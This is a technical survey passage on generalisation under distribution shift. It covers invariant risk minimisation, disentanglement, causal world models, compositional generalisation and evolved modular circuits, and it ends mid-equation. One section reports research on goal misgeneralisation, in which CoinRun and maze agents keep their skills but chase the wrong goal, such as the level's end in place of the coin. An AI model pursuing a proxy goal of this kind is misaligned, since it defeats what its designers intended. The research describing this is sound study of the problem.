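Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a network that is trained on such photographs to tell the two animals apart and then fails on cows standing on a beach, because it has learned to classify the landscape. The green background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in the training data through a coincidence that may not hold elsewhere.

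More photographs from the same source wouldn't correct the mistake, because most of the new cows would also be standing on grass. Adding photographs from a second source might correct it. If 80% of cows are on pasture in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass depends on where the pictures come from, while the shape of a cow is the same in both.

Before training starts, researchers often discard evidence about which patterns hold across different conditions. The handwriting in MNIST, a standard collection of digits, came from different groups of writers working under different conditions. Its creators shuffled the data so that the training and test sets had similar mixtures of writers, but this also removed the information about which patterns hold for every writer.

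### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues used MNIST to build a task with one lasting clue, the digit's shape, and one spurious clue, its colour. The network has to label each image as a low digit (0 to 4) or a high digit (5 to 9), but the researchers reversed the label of a random 25% of the images. They then coloured each digit red or green, mostly according to its label in training and mostly the opposite way in the test. The table shows how often each clue matches the label.

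| Clue | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

If a network pools the two training environments in equal parts, colour is right 85% of the time. When shape and colour disagree, colour is right in

0.85 × 0.25 / (0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75) ≈ 65%

of cases. The best rule for the pooled data is therefore to follow colour every time, which is right for only 10% of the test images. A single source in which colour was always 85% reliable would produce exactly the same mixture of shapes, colours and labels. Even with unlimited data, a learner that sees only the mixture can't tell that one clue is stable and the other isn't.

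### Invariant risk minimisation

A learner that knows which environment each image came from can look for a relation that is the same in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides the learner into two parts, a representation Φ that extracts features from the input and a classifier *w* that turns them into an answer. It looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment at once:

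minimise Σₑ Rₑ(*w* ∘ Φ), where *w* must also minimise Rₑ(*w* ∘ Φ) in each environment *e* separately

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment *e*, and *w* ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then *w*. Colour fails the condition because the ideal classifier would rely on it more in one environment than in the other.

Solving this exactly is very difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. They let Φ produce the final score, fix *w* at 1, and measure whether the loss in each environment would change if *w* moved slightly:

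minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(*w* × Φ) at *w* = 1)²]

The slope is zero if 1 is already the best multiplier for that environment. The number λ sets how much accuracy the learner gives up to make the slopes small.

We can work this out by hand for the coloured digits if we write each label, shape and colour as 1 or −1 and use squared error. Suppose the learner predicts the label as *a* times one clue. If the clue matches the label with probability *p*, the slope is 2*a*(*a* − ρ), where ρ = 2*p* − 1. For colour, ρ is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, so the best single value of *a* for the pooled data is 0.7. For shape, ρ is 0.5 in both.

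| Prediction | Total error | Slopes | Sum of squared slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | 1.02 | 0.14 and −0.14 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 × shape | 1.50 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, colour has a much lower total than shape. Shape has the lower total once λ is above about 12. Combining shape with colour also incurs the penalty, because any weighted sum of the two clues that uses colour has a nonzero slope in at least one environment.

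With real images and networks, the results were as follows.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the pooled data | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on uncoloured digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The first network did slightly better in training than colour alone allows, probably because it also memorised some images. IRM scored about 17 points lower than that network in training but about 50 points higher in the test. It came fairly close to the network trained without colour, although nobody had specified colour as the feature to ignore.

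### Why a stable relation suggests a cause

Another example from Arjovsky and colleagues has three quantities in a chain. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

X₁ also has variance σ². A learner has to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. If it uses X₁ alone, the best coefficient is 1 in every environment. If it uses both, the best coefficients are 1/(σ² + 1) for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂, which depend on the environment. They are 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when σ² is 20. The learner relies mostly on X₂, the effect of Y, because X₂ carries the noise in Y as well as the influence of X₁. But if an experimenter set X₂ to a million, Y would not change and the prediction would be far too high.

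Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is the same across all permitted environments exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the outcome Y. The permitted environments can change anything except the average value of Y given its direct causes, though the noise in Y must stay within limits. Real training data contain only a few of these environments, so a relation can be stable across every environment in the data without being causal.

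### How many environments are enough?

Suppose grass and blue sky both tend to accompany cows. Their strengths as clues are 2 and 1 in one country, and 1 and 2 in another. Neither clue is stable, but their strengths add up to 3 in both countries. A learner looking for a stable relation can therefore use grass plus sky, and it will fail on cows in a barn. A third country with strengths of 1 and 1 would expose the coincidence, because the total there is only 2.

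Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general version of this. In their model, each label produces some features whose distribution never changes and *d*ₑ features whose average differs between environments. The observed data are a linear mixture of all these features, and the learner gets unlimited examples. Apart from special cases, IRM then finds the right predictor if and only if

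number of training environments > *d*ₑ

With fewer environments, there is a predictor that uses changeable features, satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower training error than the right one, so IRM will select it. The coloured digits have one changeable feature and two training environments, so they meet the requirement, at least by this count. Photographs may have hundreds of changeable features, but few datasets come from that many labelled sources. Arjovsky and colleagues had given a higher count, but noted that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

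The result for non-linear mixtures is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the changeable features on almost all training inputs but uses them everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny, and telling it apart from the right predictor would take a number of examples that grows exponentially with *d*ₑ. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a predictor produced by ordinary training, and if the correlations reverse, it gets almost everything wrong. The penalty therefore can't rule out such a predictor, though the proof doesn't show that training a network would find it.

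IRM is also unreliable in practice. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) varied the coloured-digit task and found that the penalised version of IRM can fail, most clearly when colour was the stable clue and shape the unstable one. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original IRM code on its own versions of the coloured-digit data. In one version, each label's two colours appeared in a 60:40 ratio in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training in any version, although a network trained on uncoloured digits worked well.

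### The challenge from ordinary training

Lopez-Paz, who helped develop IRM, also co-wrote the paper with the best-known evidence against its usefulness, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). He and Gulrajani used seven image collections to compare ordinary training with eight methods designed for new environments. They trained 45,900 networks, giving each method the same number of attempts at finding good settings. No method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one percentage point. With settings chosen on held-out images from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% and IRM 66.0%.

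The results for coloured digits depend heavily on how the settings are chosen. Each figure is an average over the three possible test environments and three repetitions of the whole experiment.

| Data for choosing the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

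IRM has a clear advantage only in the last row, where the experimenter has already looked at the test environment. This is a serious problem because IRM is meant for environments that nobody has seen. The original experiment also needed careful tuning. *Fishr* (2021) reports that the experiment's settings, including a penalty weight λ of about 91,257, came from a random search over 50 attempts.

Images from the training environments are a poor guide for choosing settings because a network that relies on colour scores well on them, so the settings that look best are likely to be those that let the network keep using colour. In the same comparison framework, *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that IRM scored 21.5% and ordinary training scored 21.1% on the environment with reversed colours. The paper's own method reached 59.9%, so better results are possible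 on this task, but the paper offers no comparable evidence that they carry over to photographs.

Most of the benchmark's datasets don't pose the problem that IRM was designed for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, except in the coloured digits, a new environment changes how the images look but probably not how they should be labelled. Arjovsky and colleagues had already argued that ordinary training should do well in such cases, because the people who label photographs apply much the same rule everywhere.

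The benchmark is also a weak test of how well a method performs in the worst environments. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) points out that each of the benchmark's five photograph-based collections contains only four or six environments, too few to compare anything but average performance. IRM's average was still lower, at 61.6% against 63.3%.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the extra penalties do harm by raising the training error. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising that error. This could help when several predictors fit the training data equally well, but it seems less promising for the coloured digits, where any predictor that ignores colour has a higher training error.

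Even for ordinary training in the benchmark, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz randomly cropped and flipped the images in the photograph collections, altered their colours and turned some of them grey. They describe these changes as a way of removing features. A network can't rely on the exact shade of the background if the shade keeps changing while the label stays the same. This works without a label for each environment, but the experimenter has to guess which features to disturb. They didn't allow colour changes in the coloured-digit task because those would solve it immediately.

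### Recovering hidden factors

IRM learns from labelled data. A harder problem is to recover the separate factors behind unlabelled data, such as the size and brightness of an object in a picture. Researchers call a representation disentangled if it encodes these factors separately.

Suppose that size *a* and brightness *b* are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution. Now define two mixtures of them:

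*u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2

*v* = (*a* − *b*)/√2

*u* and *v* are also independent and standard normal. Worlds that vary in size and brightness or in *u* and *v* can produce exactly the same pictures, in the same proportions, so no learner can tell from the pictures alone which pair is the real one.

Locatello and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many other sets of factors would produce the same data while mixing up the original ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data wouldn't show which set is the original. But the theorem covers arbitrary data sources and learners without suitable assumptions. Real data may have additional structure, and a learner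 may happen to prefer the right solution.

Change can supply the missing information. Suppose that in a second environment the variance of size rises from 1 to 4, while brightness varies as before. Size and brightness are still independent, but *u* and *v* now have a correlation of

(4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6

Only the original factors are independent in both environments, so the learner can now identify them, though it can't tell which is which or which direction counts as positive. This works only because the factors' variances changed by different amounts. If both had risen to 4, *u* and *v* would have stayed independent, and the second environment would not have helped identify the factors.

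Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, extend this idea to non-linear mixtures that change over time. They cut a recording into segments and train a network to tell which segment each observation came from, which requires the network to represent whatever differs between segments. With unlimited data, the network's features are linear mixtures of simple functions of the original factors, such as their squares, and a further step can often undo the mixing.

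The guarantee requires the factors to be independent of each other within each segment, with distributions from a particular mathematical family. The process that turns factors into observations must be smooth, reversible and the same throughout. The distributions must also change between segments in enough different ways, because factors that rise and fall together remain hard to separate. The amount and pattern of change therefore matter as well as its speed (see section 7).

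### A coin that never moves

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and must reach a coin on the right without hitting an obstacle. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it as a test of generalisation, because a program can generate as many different levels as an experimenter wants. Agents that train on enough levels learn to play new ones well.

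Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 game levels, each with a coin at the far right. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, they still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

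In every training level, "go to the coin" and "go to the right" led to the same place and the same reward. Another 100,000 levels like these would have varied the obstacles without giving the agent any reason to prefer the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the 100,000 training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. Randomising its position in more levels helped further.

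The number of coins collected can make the original agent look better than it was. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) found that an agent trained with the coin at the end still collected it in 59.13% of the test levels. But an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident 55.50% of the time. The 3.63-point difference might only mean that the first agent was better at staying alive.

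*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent could find it anywhere in new levels. Varying the coin's position within that small region was evidently enough for the agent to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

The same remedy was less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. Placing the cheese at random in a region around the corner during training helped more as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a clue until the region was quite large. A coincidence may therefore have to fail often, or by a wide margin, before a learner stops relying on it. The amount of variation needed depends on which feature is easier for the learner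 to use.

In another maze, the agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the test offered a yellow gem and a red line, they went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Either choice was consistent with their training, because the rewarded object had always been both yellow and a line.

Even different parts of one agent can learn to rely on different coincidences. In the CoinRun agent, one component chose actions and another estimated how much reward to expect. The reward estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The component estimating reward had apparently learned to associate the wall with reward, while the one choosing actions had learned to move right.

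### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must learn a causal model to cope with a large enough set of changes, and that a collection of useful habits is not enough. A causal model, in their sense, is a diagram of which variables directly influence which others, together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, it predicts what happens when someone interferes with a variable.

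The theorem concerns an agent that makes some observations and then a decision, which earns a reward that depends on the state of the world. It rests on the following assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the part of the world that determines the reward. Labelling an image meets this condition, but playing CoinRun doesn't.
- The best decision isn't the same for every possible state of affairs, so adapting to changes actually matters.
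- The agent has a best policy for every change in a large set. The set includes fixing a variable at some value, shifting it or otherwise remapping its values without reference to other variables, and also choosing among such changes at random with any probabilities.

Under these assumptions, the agent's policies are enough to reconstruct the causal model of every variable that influences the reward, except in finely tuned cases. For example, a variable might affect how much the reward varies but not its average, so it never changes the best decision.

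The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent has to guess whether it will rain and earns 1 for a right guess. We want to find the probability of rain, *q*, from the agent's decisions alone. We tell it that with probability *p* someone will prevent the rain, and that otherwise no one will interfere. The chance of rain is then (1 − *p*)*q*, and a perfect agent switches from "rain" to "dry" when this falls to one half. If it switches at *p* = 0.375, then *q* must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. We could repeat the procedure with another variable, such as air pressure, forced to a fixed value to find out whether that variable affects rain. Richens and Everitt show how to combine such tests to recover the whole model.

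No real agent is perfect, but the result also has an approximate version. If the agent loses at most a small amount of reward δ under every change, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to δ. Weak causal links may then be missing from the diagram. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good policies under the same kinds of change.

The theorem shows that the agent's policies contain the information in a causal model, but not that a network stores a causal diagram or uses one to make decisions. It also assumes that the agent can cope with far more changes than it is likely to meet in training, and that it knows which change has occurred. An agent that copes with only a few changes could still rely on habits, so success in a few new environments is weak evidence of causal knowledge.

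*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, judging by its title, drops the first assumption and extends the claim to tasks in which the agent's decision affects the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also examine what capable agents must have learned.

The theorem implies that ambiguity about causes in the training data limits robustness. Suppose a learner knows exactly how often each combination of symptom and disease occurs in one hospital. These frequencies are compatible with the disease causing the symptom and, in general, with the reverse. If a drug suppresses the symptom, the disease remains just as common in the first case but not in the second. Records from patients who took the drug could therefore show which is true, while more records from the same hospital under the same conditions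 couldn't.

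## Parts that recur in new combinations

Someone who has seen red circles, red stars and blue circles can usually make sense of a blue star. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, meaning success on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. It matters because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten shapes and ten colours make 100 combinations, and adding ten sizes makes 1,000.

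### Ten shapes and ten colours

Suppose a shop sells badges in ten shapes and ten colours, and each price is the sum of an amount for the shape and an amount for the colour:

price = *a*(shape) + *b*(colour)

A red circle costs 5, a red star 8 and a blue circle 7. The star costs 3 more than the circle in red, so it must also cost 3 more in blue, which makes the blue star 10. A customer who knows the price of every shape in red, and of the circle in every colour, can work out any other price in the same way. With ten shapes and ten colours, the customer needs 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 prices, because the red circle is on both lists, and can work out the other 81.

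Other sets of 19 badges also work, as long as they link all the shapes and colours, so that we can get from any shape or colour to any other through badges whose prices we know. For example, the red star, red circle and blue circle take us from star to red to circle to blue.

Now suppose that the customer knows 50 prices, in two separate blocks. Five of the shapes come in five of the colours, and the other five shapes come in the other five colours. Raising the amounts for the first five shapes by 2 and lowering those for the first five colours by 2 would leave all 50 known prices the same, but it would change the price of every badge that combines a shape from one block with a colour from the other. The known prices therefore don't determine any of the other 50, but learning one of those would determine the rest.

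The arrangement of the examples can matter more than their number. If we picked 50 badges at random, they would link all the shapes and colours about 99% of the time. Nineteen random badges would usually not be enough, since on average they leave out about two of the shapes and colours. With more properties, we need a smaller share of the possible combinations. Six properties with ten values each make a million combinations, but 55 suitable examples would determine every price.

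All of this holds only for a learner that assumes additivity. A learner that treats each badge as a separate case must still learn all 81 prices. The assumption may also be wrong, for instance if the shop adds a surcharge for silver stars. Some set of amounts will always fit nineteen linked prices exactly, so the learner can't test the assumption until it sees a twentieth.

### Circuits evolved for changing goals

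Evolution doesn't assume that a problem has parts, but a changing environment can favour organisms whose structure reflects those parts. Kashtan and Alon (2005) demonstrated this in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* with simulated electronic circuits. The circuits consisted of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. Each circuit had four inputs and one output, and its fitness was the share of the 16 possible inputs for which it gave the right answer. The goal alternated between

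(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The two goals require different answers for eight of the 16 inputs, but they share both XOR subproblems and differ only in the final step.

In Kashtan and Alon's experiments, evolution with a fixed goal produced tangled circuits with no separate part for each subproblem. When the goal switched every 20 generations between different ways of combining the same two XORs, evolution produced circuits with one module for each XOR and a third that combined their outputs. After each switch, evolution had to change only the third module. Kashtan and Alon call goals that change in this way "modularly varying".

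*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains why simulated evolution towards a fixed goal usually produces non-modular solutions. These far outnumber modular solutions and are usually slightly better. Even if the population starts with a modular design, its modules can be connected in so many ways that one of the new connections almost always increases fitness.

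A common measure of modularity is

Q = Σᵢ [lᵢ/L − (dᵢ/2L)²]

where L is the total number of connections, lᵢ is the number inside module *i*, and dᵢ is the number of connection ends in that module. Suppose a network has two equal modules and 12 connections. Q is 0.5 if all 12 are inside the modules, 0.33 if two run between them, and 0 if six do, which is about what random wiring would give.

Changing the goal can also speed up evolution. In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) counted the generations that a random population needed to reach a given goal. In certain cases, populations whose goal kept changing reached it in far fewer generations than populations whose goal stayed fixed, and modularly varying goals gave the largest speed-up. The speed-up was also larger for harder goals. They suggest that the changes push populations away from local fitness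 maxima, which are designs that any small change would make worse, even though better ones exist.

### New goals made from old parts

A population that has alternated between two goals may have become good only at switching between them. To test for generalisation, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, gave evolved populations new goals. The experiments again used NAND circuits, and also simulated RNA molecules, which fold into shapes that depend on their sequence. The RNA target was a cloverleaf shape, and each change of goal opened or closed one of its loops.

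After a few thousand generations of changing goals, the populations could often adapt to a familiar goal within one generation, usually through one or two mutations. Populations that evolved under a fixed goal took a dozen times as many generations to adapt to a related one. The populations that adapted quickly had acquired what Parter and colleagues call genetic triggers, positions in the genome where one mutation switches a whole module from one prepared state to another.

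For the circuits, the researchers defined a family of related goals:

*f*(*g*(x, y), *h*(w, z))

Each of *f*, *g* and *h* can be any of the 16 functions of two inputs, so the family contains at most 16³ = 4,096 of the 65,536 possible goals with four inputs. Some test goals combined familiar subproblems in a new way, while others replaced one subproblem with a new one.

The researchers then made equal numbers of circuits or molecules from the two kinds of population compete. The table shows how often the descendants of those from populations with a history of changing goals took over.

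| New goal | Circuits | RNA |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subproblems in a new combination | About 75% | About 68% |
| One new subproblem | About 70% | No clear advantage in speed of adaptation |
| Random goal | About 50% | Not reported |

Changing goals had therefore helped the circuits adapt only to goals that divided the four inputs in the same way as before. Parter and colleagues also found that a mutation in one module affected the other modules less than in circuits evolved under a fixed goal, with a median effect of 0.01 instead of 0.04, so evolution could alter one part without damaging the rest.

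When the goal alternated between random functions, evolution typically found no solution that could adapt quickly to both. Some pairs of unrelated goals happen to have solutions only a few mutations apart, and populations learned to switch between those goals. But these populations adapted very poorly to new goals, which Parter and colleagues describe as memory without generalisation.

The circuits that evolved under modularly varying goals were adaptable, but they usually needed more gates than the best circuit for a single goal. Once the goal stopped changing, even slight selection for smaller circuits removed most of the adaptability within a few tens of generations, so a population keeps its modules only while something favours them. Switching periods across several orders of magnitude worked, so the exact rate of change mattered less here than in some of the experiments in section 7.

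### Other explanations for modules

Modules can also evolve without any change of goal. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small neural networks to examine a grid of eight pixels and report whether both the left and right sides contained an object. They selected some populations only for accuracy and others for short connections as well. After 25,000 generations, the modularity score Q was 0.18 with selection for accuracy alone and 0.42 with selection for both. The networks selected for both processed the left and right sides in separate modules in 56% of runs, and the others never did.

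Penalising connections also made the networks more accurate. The median network evolved with the penalty answered every case correctly, compared with 98% without it. Networks with and without tangled connections can both be perfect, but the tangled ones are harder to improve, and selection for accuracy alone does not move a population away from them. When the task changed to detecting an object on either side, networks that had evolved with the penalty adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

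In this experiment, a connection cost produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their most effective, and combining the two produced more. Clune and colleagues doubt that changing goals can explain most modularity in nature, because nobody knows how many environments change in a modular way or whether they do so often enough. Some evidence from bacteria does support a role for changing goals, since metabolic networks tend to be more modular in species whose environments change more often.

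A connection cost also made networks more modular when the task, reporting whether any four pixels were black, didn't divide into parts. So a modular structure is weak evidence that a network has found the parts of its problem.

Whether modules evolve can also depend on details of the simulation unrelated to the goals. In *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018) studied networks of ten genes that had to return to a target pattern of activity after random disturbances. After 500 generations, they added a second target that was the same for five of the genes and reversed for the other five. Modularity had increased at that point in earlier work with this model, but it fell in their first experiments.

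The difference came from how the simulation chose the parents of each generation. Modularity fell when the ten best networks always survived and small contests decided which others could reproduce. It rose when no network was guaranteed to survive and each network's chance of reproducing was proportional to its fitness. Modularity also evolved far more often when each generation faced a new random set of disturbances than when every generation faced the same set, much as noisy targets helped evolution to generalise in section 7.

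Even when modular networks appeared, they remained a small minority of the population. Qin and colleagues could often make a tangled network fitter by deleting every connection between its modules. They couldn't fully explain why these fitter networks hadn't evolved.

Kashtan and Alon had also reported modules in small neural networks that evolved on a grid task like Clune's, with the goal alternating between "both sides" and "either side". An informal attempt to repeat this in 2022 produced only networks without modules, whether the goal was fixed or changing, across a wide range of mutation rates and population sizes. The attempt didn't copy the original selection method exactly, and Qin's results suggest that this may matter.

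Another possible explanation is that repeatedly switching between the same two goals rewards any network that handles the switch well, whether or not it is modular. Parter's experiments with unrelated goals show that such solutions can exist. This shortcut would be less useful with a larger set of goals that share the same subproblems, just as storing tasks is less useful when there are more of them (section 5). But Clune and colleagues did obtain modular networks by alternating between two goals, so the original result can't be dismissed.

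### Neural networks and missing combinations

Neural networks trained in the usual way don't necessarily learn to combine parts in a regular way. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) trained recurrent networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In training, "jump" appeared only by itself, while the other verbs also appeared in longer commands. The networks learned to translate "jump" by itself but almost always failed on commands such as "jump twice".

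A learner that treated every verb the same way would have needed only the single command, just as one known price is enough for a new shape of badge. The networks had no such constraint, and nothing in training corrected them for treating "jump" as a special case.

Richer experience can help a learning system handle new combinations of familiar parts. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to follow instructions about objects in a simulated room, then gave it new instructions. It followed these better when training had included more objects and words, when its view was centred on itself, and when it received many varied views as it moved around. The varied views added no new combinations of words, but they probably helped the agent to recognise an object in different surroundings, which would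 make it easier to reuse what it had learned about that object.

*Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which a learner can identify the parts. In its setting, every task mixes some of a few hidden modules. The training tasks must include every module and must not split the modules into groups that are never mixed with each other. A learner can then identify the modules without practising every combination, even though the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of modules. This guarantee applies to a learner with the right kind of modular design. Dividing a network into modules doesn't by itself ensure that each module will take on a different subproblem.

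Ordinary networks may not need a special design to handle new combinations if they are large enough. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that larger networks with more training data learned to handle new combinations of task modules. This held for several ways of describing a task to the network, provided the training tasks covered enough of the possible combinations. They also proved that an ordinary network can represent such a family of tasks with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The proof does not show that training will find this solution.

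These results are compatible with Lake and Baroni's, because Lake and Baroni's training data barely covered "jump". Scale may therefore make up for a missing assumption, but only with many more combinations than the minimum of 19 in the badge example. Redhardt and colleagues also point out that even the most capable models often fail to combine familiar parts. In their experiments, a linear probe could read the parts of the task from the internal activity of networks that succeeded. How well the probe could do this was also related to image generators' failures to combine familiar concepts.

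### A grammar of nested rules

In language, parts also combine into larger parts, with letters forming words, words forming phrases, and phrases forming sentences. The random hierarchy model is a toy grammar with this kind of structure. It starts with one symbol and replaces it with a short string of symbols, chosen from several equally likely options. It then replaces each of those symbols in the same way, and continues for a fixed number of levels. The rules are chosen at random, but two different symbols never produce the same string.

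Suppose the grammar has three levels with 16 symbols at each, and each symbol can be replaced by any of four pairs of symbols. The grammar then has 16 × 4 × 3 = 192 rules. Producing one string takes seven choices of replacement (one at the top level, two at the next and four at the last), so the grammar can produce 16 × 4⁷ = 262,144 different strings of eight symbols. With a fourth level, it would have 256 rules and about 17 billion strings.

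Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, trained networks to name the top symbol from the finished string. The number of examples that deep networks needed was roughly

number of top symbols × *m*^L

where *m* is the number of replacements for each symbol and L is the number of levels. In our example, this is 16 × 4³ = 1,024, or 0.4% of the possible strings.

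The networks needed so few training examples because many pairs are interchangeable. If two pairs can replace the same symbol, they occur equally often with each top symbol, and a network can use this to group them. Treating each group as one symbol turns the string of eight into a string of four, and the network can then group interchangeable pairs in the shorter string. Each group is an abstraction because it leaves out which of its pairs appeared.

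Adding a level of rules weakens the connection between the lowest pairs and the top symbol, so the network needs about *m* times as many examples to detect it. In our example, one more level quadruples the number of examples needed but multiplies the number of strings by 65,536. Shallow networks, which can't form groups level by level, needed far more examples than deep ones.

The same kind of grammar can show when a generator composes new data and when it copies. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) demonstrates that the number of examples a diffusion model needs to learn such a grammar also grows as a power of the length of the data, not exponentially. The model learns rules for neighbouring symbols first and needs more examples to learn rules that connect distant parts of the string. With too few examples, its output can be correct over short stretches but inconsistent as a whole.

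In one experiment, a diffusion model trained on 256 strings from a grammar produced valid output only by copying them, but about 4,096 strings were enough for it to learn the grammar's rules. These numbers depend on the grammar, just as the critical size in section 4 depends on the rule. Even with enough examples, a model can start copying later in training, as the face generators in section 4 did.

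Favero also looks for signs of this structure in real images and text. If we add a little noise to a photograph and let a diffusion model remove it, the new picture shows the same kind of thing as the original. Beyond a certain amount of noise, the subject tends to change suddenly, but the new picture can still contain small features of the old one. The toy grammar predicts this sudden change, and it appeared in experiments on both images and language. This supports the idea that natural data have parts within parts, although real language has exceptions and uneven frequencies that the grammar leaves out.

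### Shape and colour inside a network

The badge example has a counterpart in the geometry of a network's internal activity. Section 1 introduced α, which measures whether the direction from circle to square is the same for red pictures as for blue ones. Yang and colleagues explain what makes these directions parallel by splitting the average activity for each kind of picture into four parts:

activity = M + *s***S** + *c***C** + *sc***X**

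Here *s* is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and *c* is 1 for red and −1 for blue. M is the overall average, **S** is the effect of shape, **C** is the effect of colour, and **X** is an interaction that depends on the pairing, like the surcharge for silver stars. The direction from circle to square is 2(**S** + **X**) in red and 2(**S** − **X**) in blue. If there is no interaction, the two are identical, and shape and colour simply add. If **S** and **X** are at right angles,

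α = (|**S**|² − |**X**|²) / (|**S**|² + |**X**|²)

An interaction half as long as the shape effect gives α = 0.6.

The training inputs and the target answers can be divided into the same parts, and section 1's formula for the final α depends on the interaction in both. The table shows how different target answers change the final α in the simplest network when the inputs have an α of 0.6.

| Squared interaction relative to squared shape effect in the answers | Final α |
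|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0 |

The first row is a common way of labelling data, with one output for shape and another for colour. Training on such labels completely removes the interaction that was present in this network's inputs. In the last row, the answers depend mostly on the pairing, for example on whether a picture shows either a red square or a blue circle. The network loses the abstraction that its inputs had. The final α is positive only if the α of the inputs and the α of the answers add up to more than zero.

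When Yang and colleagues trained a deep network on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, however, α did not rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1. One reason may be the non-linear step that each unit applies to its input. The researchers prove that two common versions of this step weaken abstraction, and they find the effect in an image model, DINOv3, and a language model, Gemma 4. Removing non-linear steps helped linear probes carry over to new conditions. In recordings from macaques, abstraction increased along the sequence of brain areas that process visual objects.

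The theory covers only two properties with two values each, and all four combinations appear equally often in training. It shows how the answers shape the geometry of a network's activity, but not whether the directions would still become parallel if the training data lacked one combination, such as the blue square.

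## Order, difficulty and the choice of the next task

A pupil could work through the same page of sums from easiest to hardest, from hardest to easiest or in random order. A curriculum is a deliberate order or choice of training material, usually by difficulty. It can change how quickly a learner reaches a given ability, and it can also change which solution the learner reaches.

Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, and its error on the full training set is

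(*w*² − 1)² + 0.3*w* + 0.4

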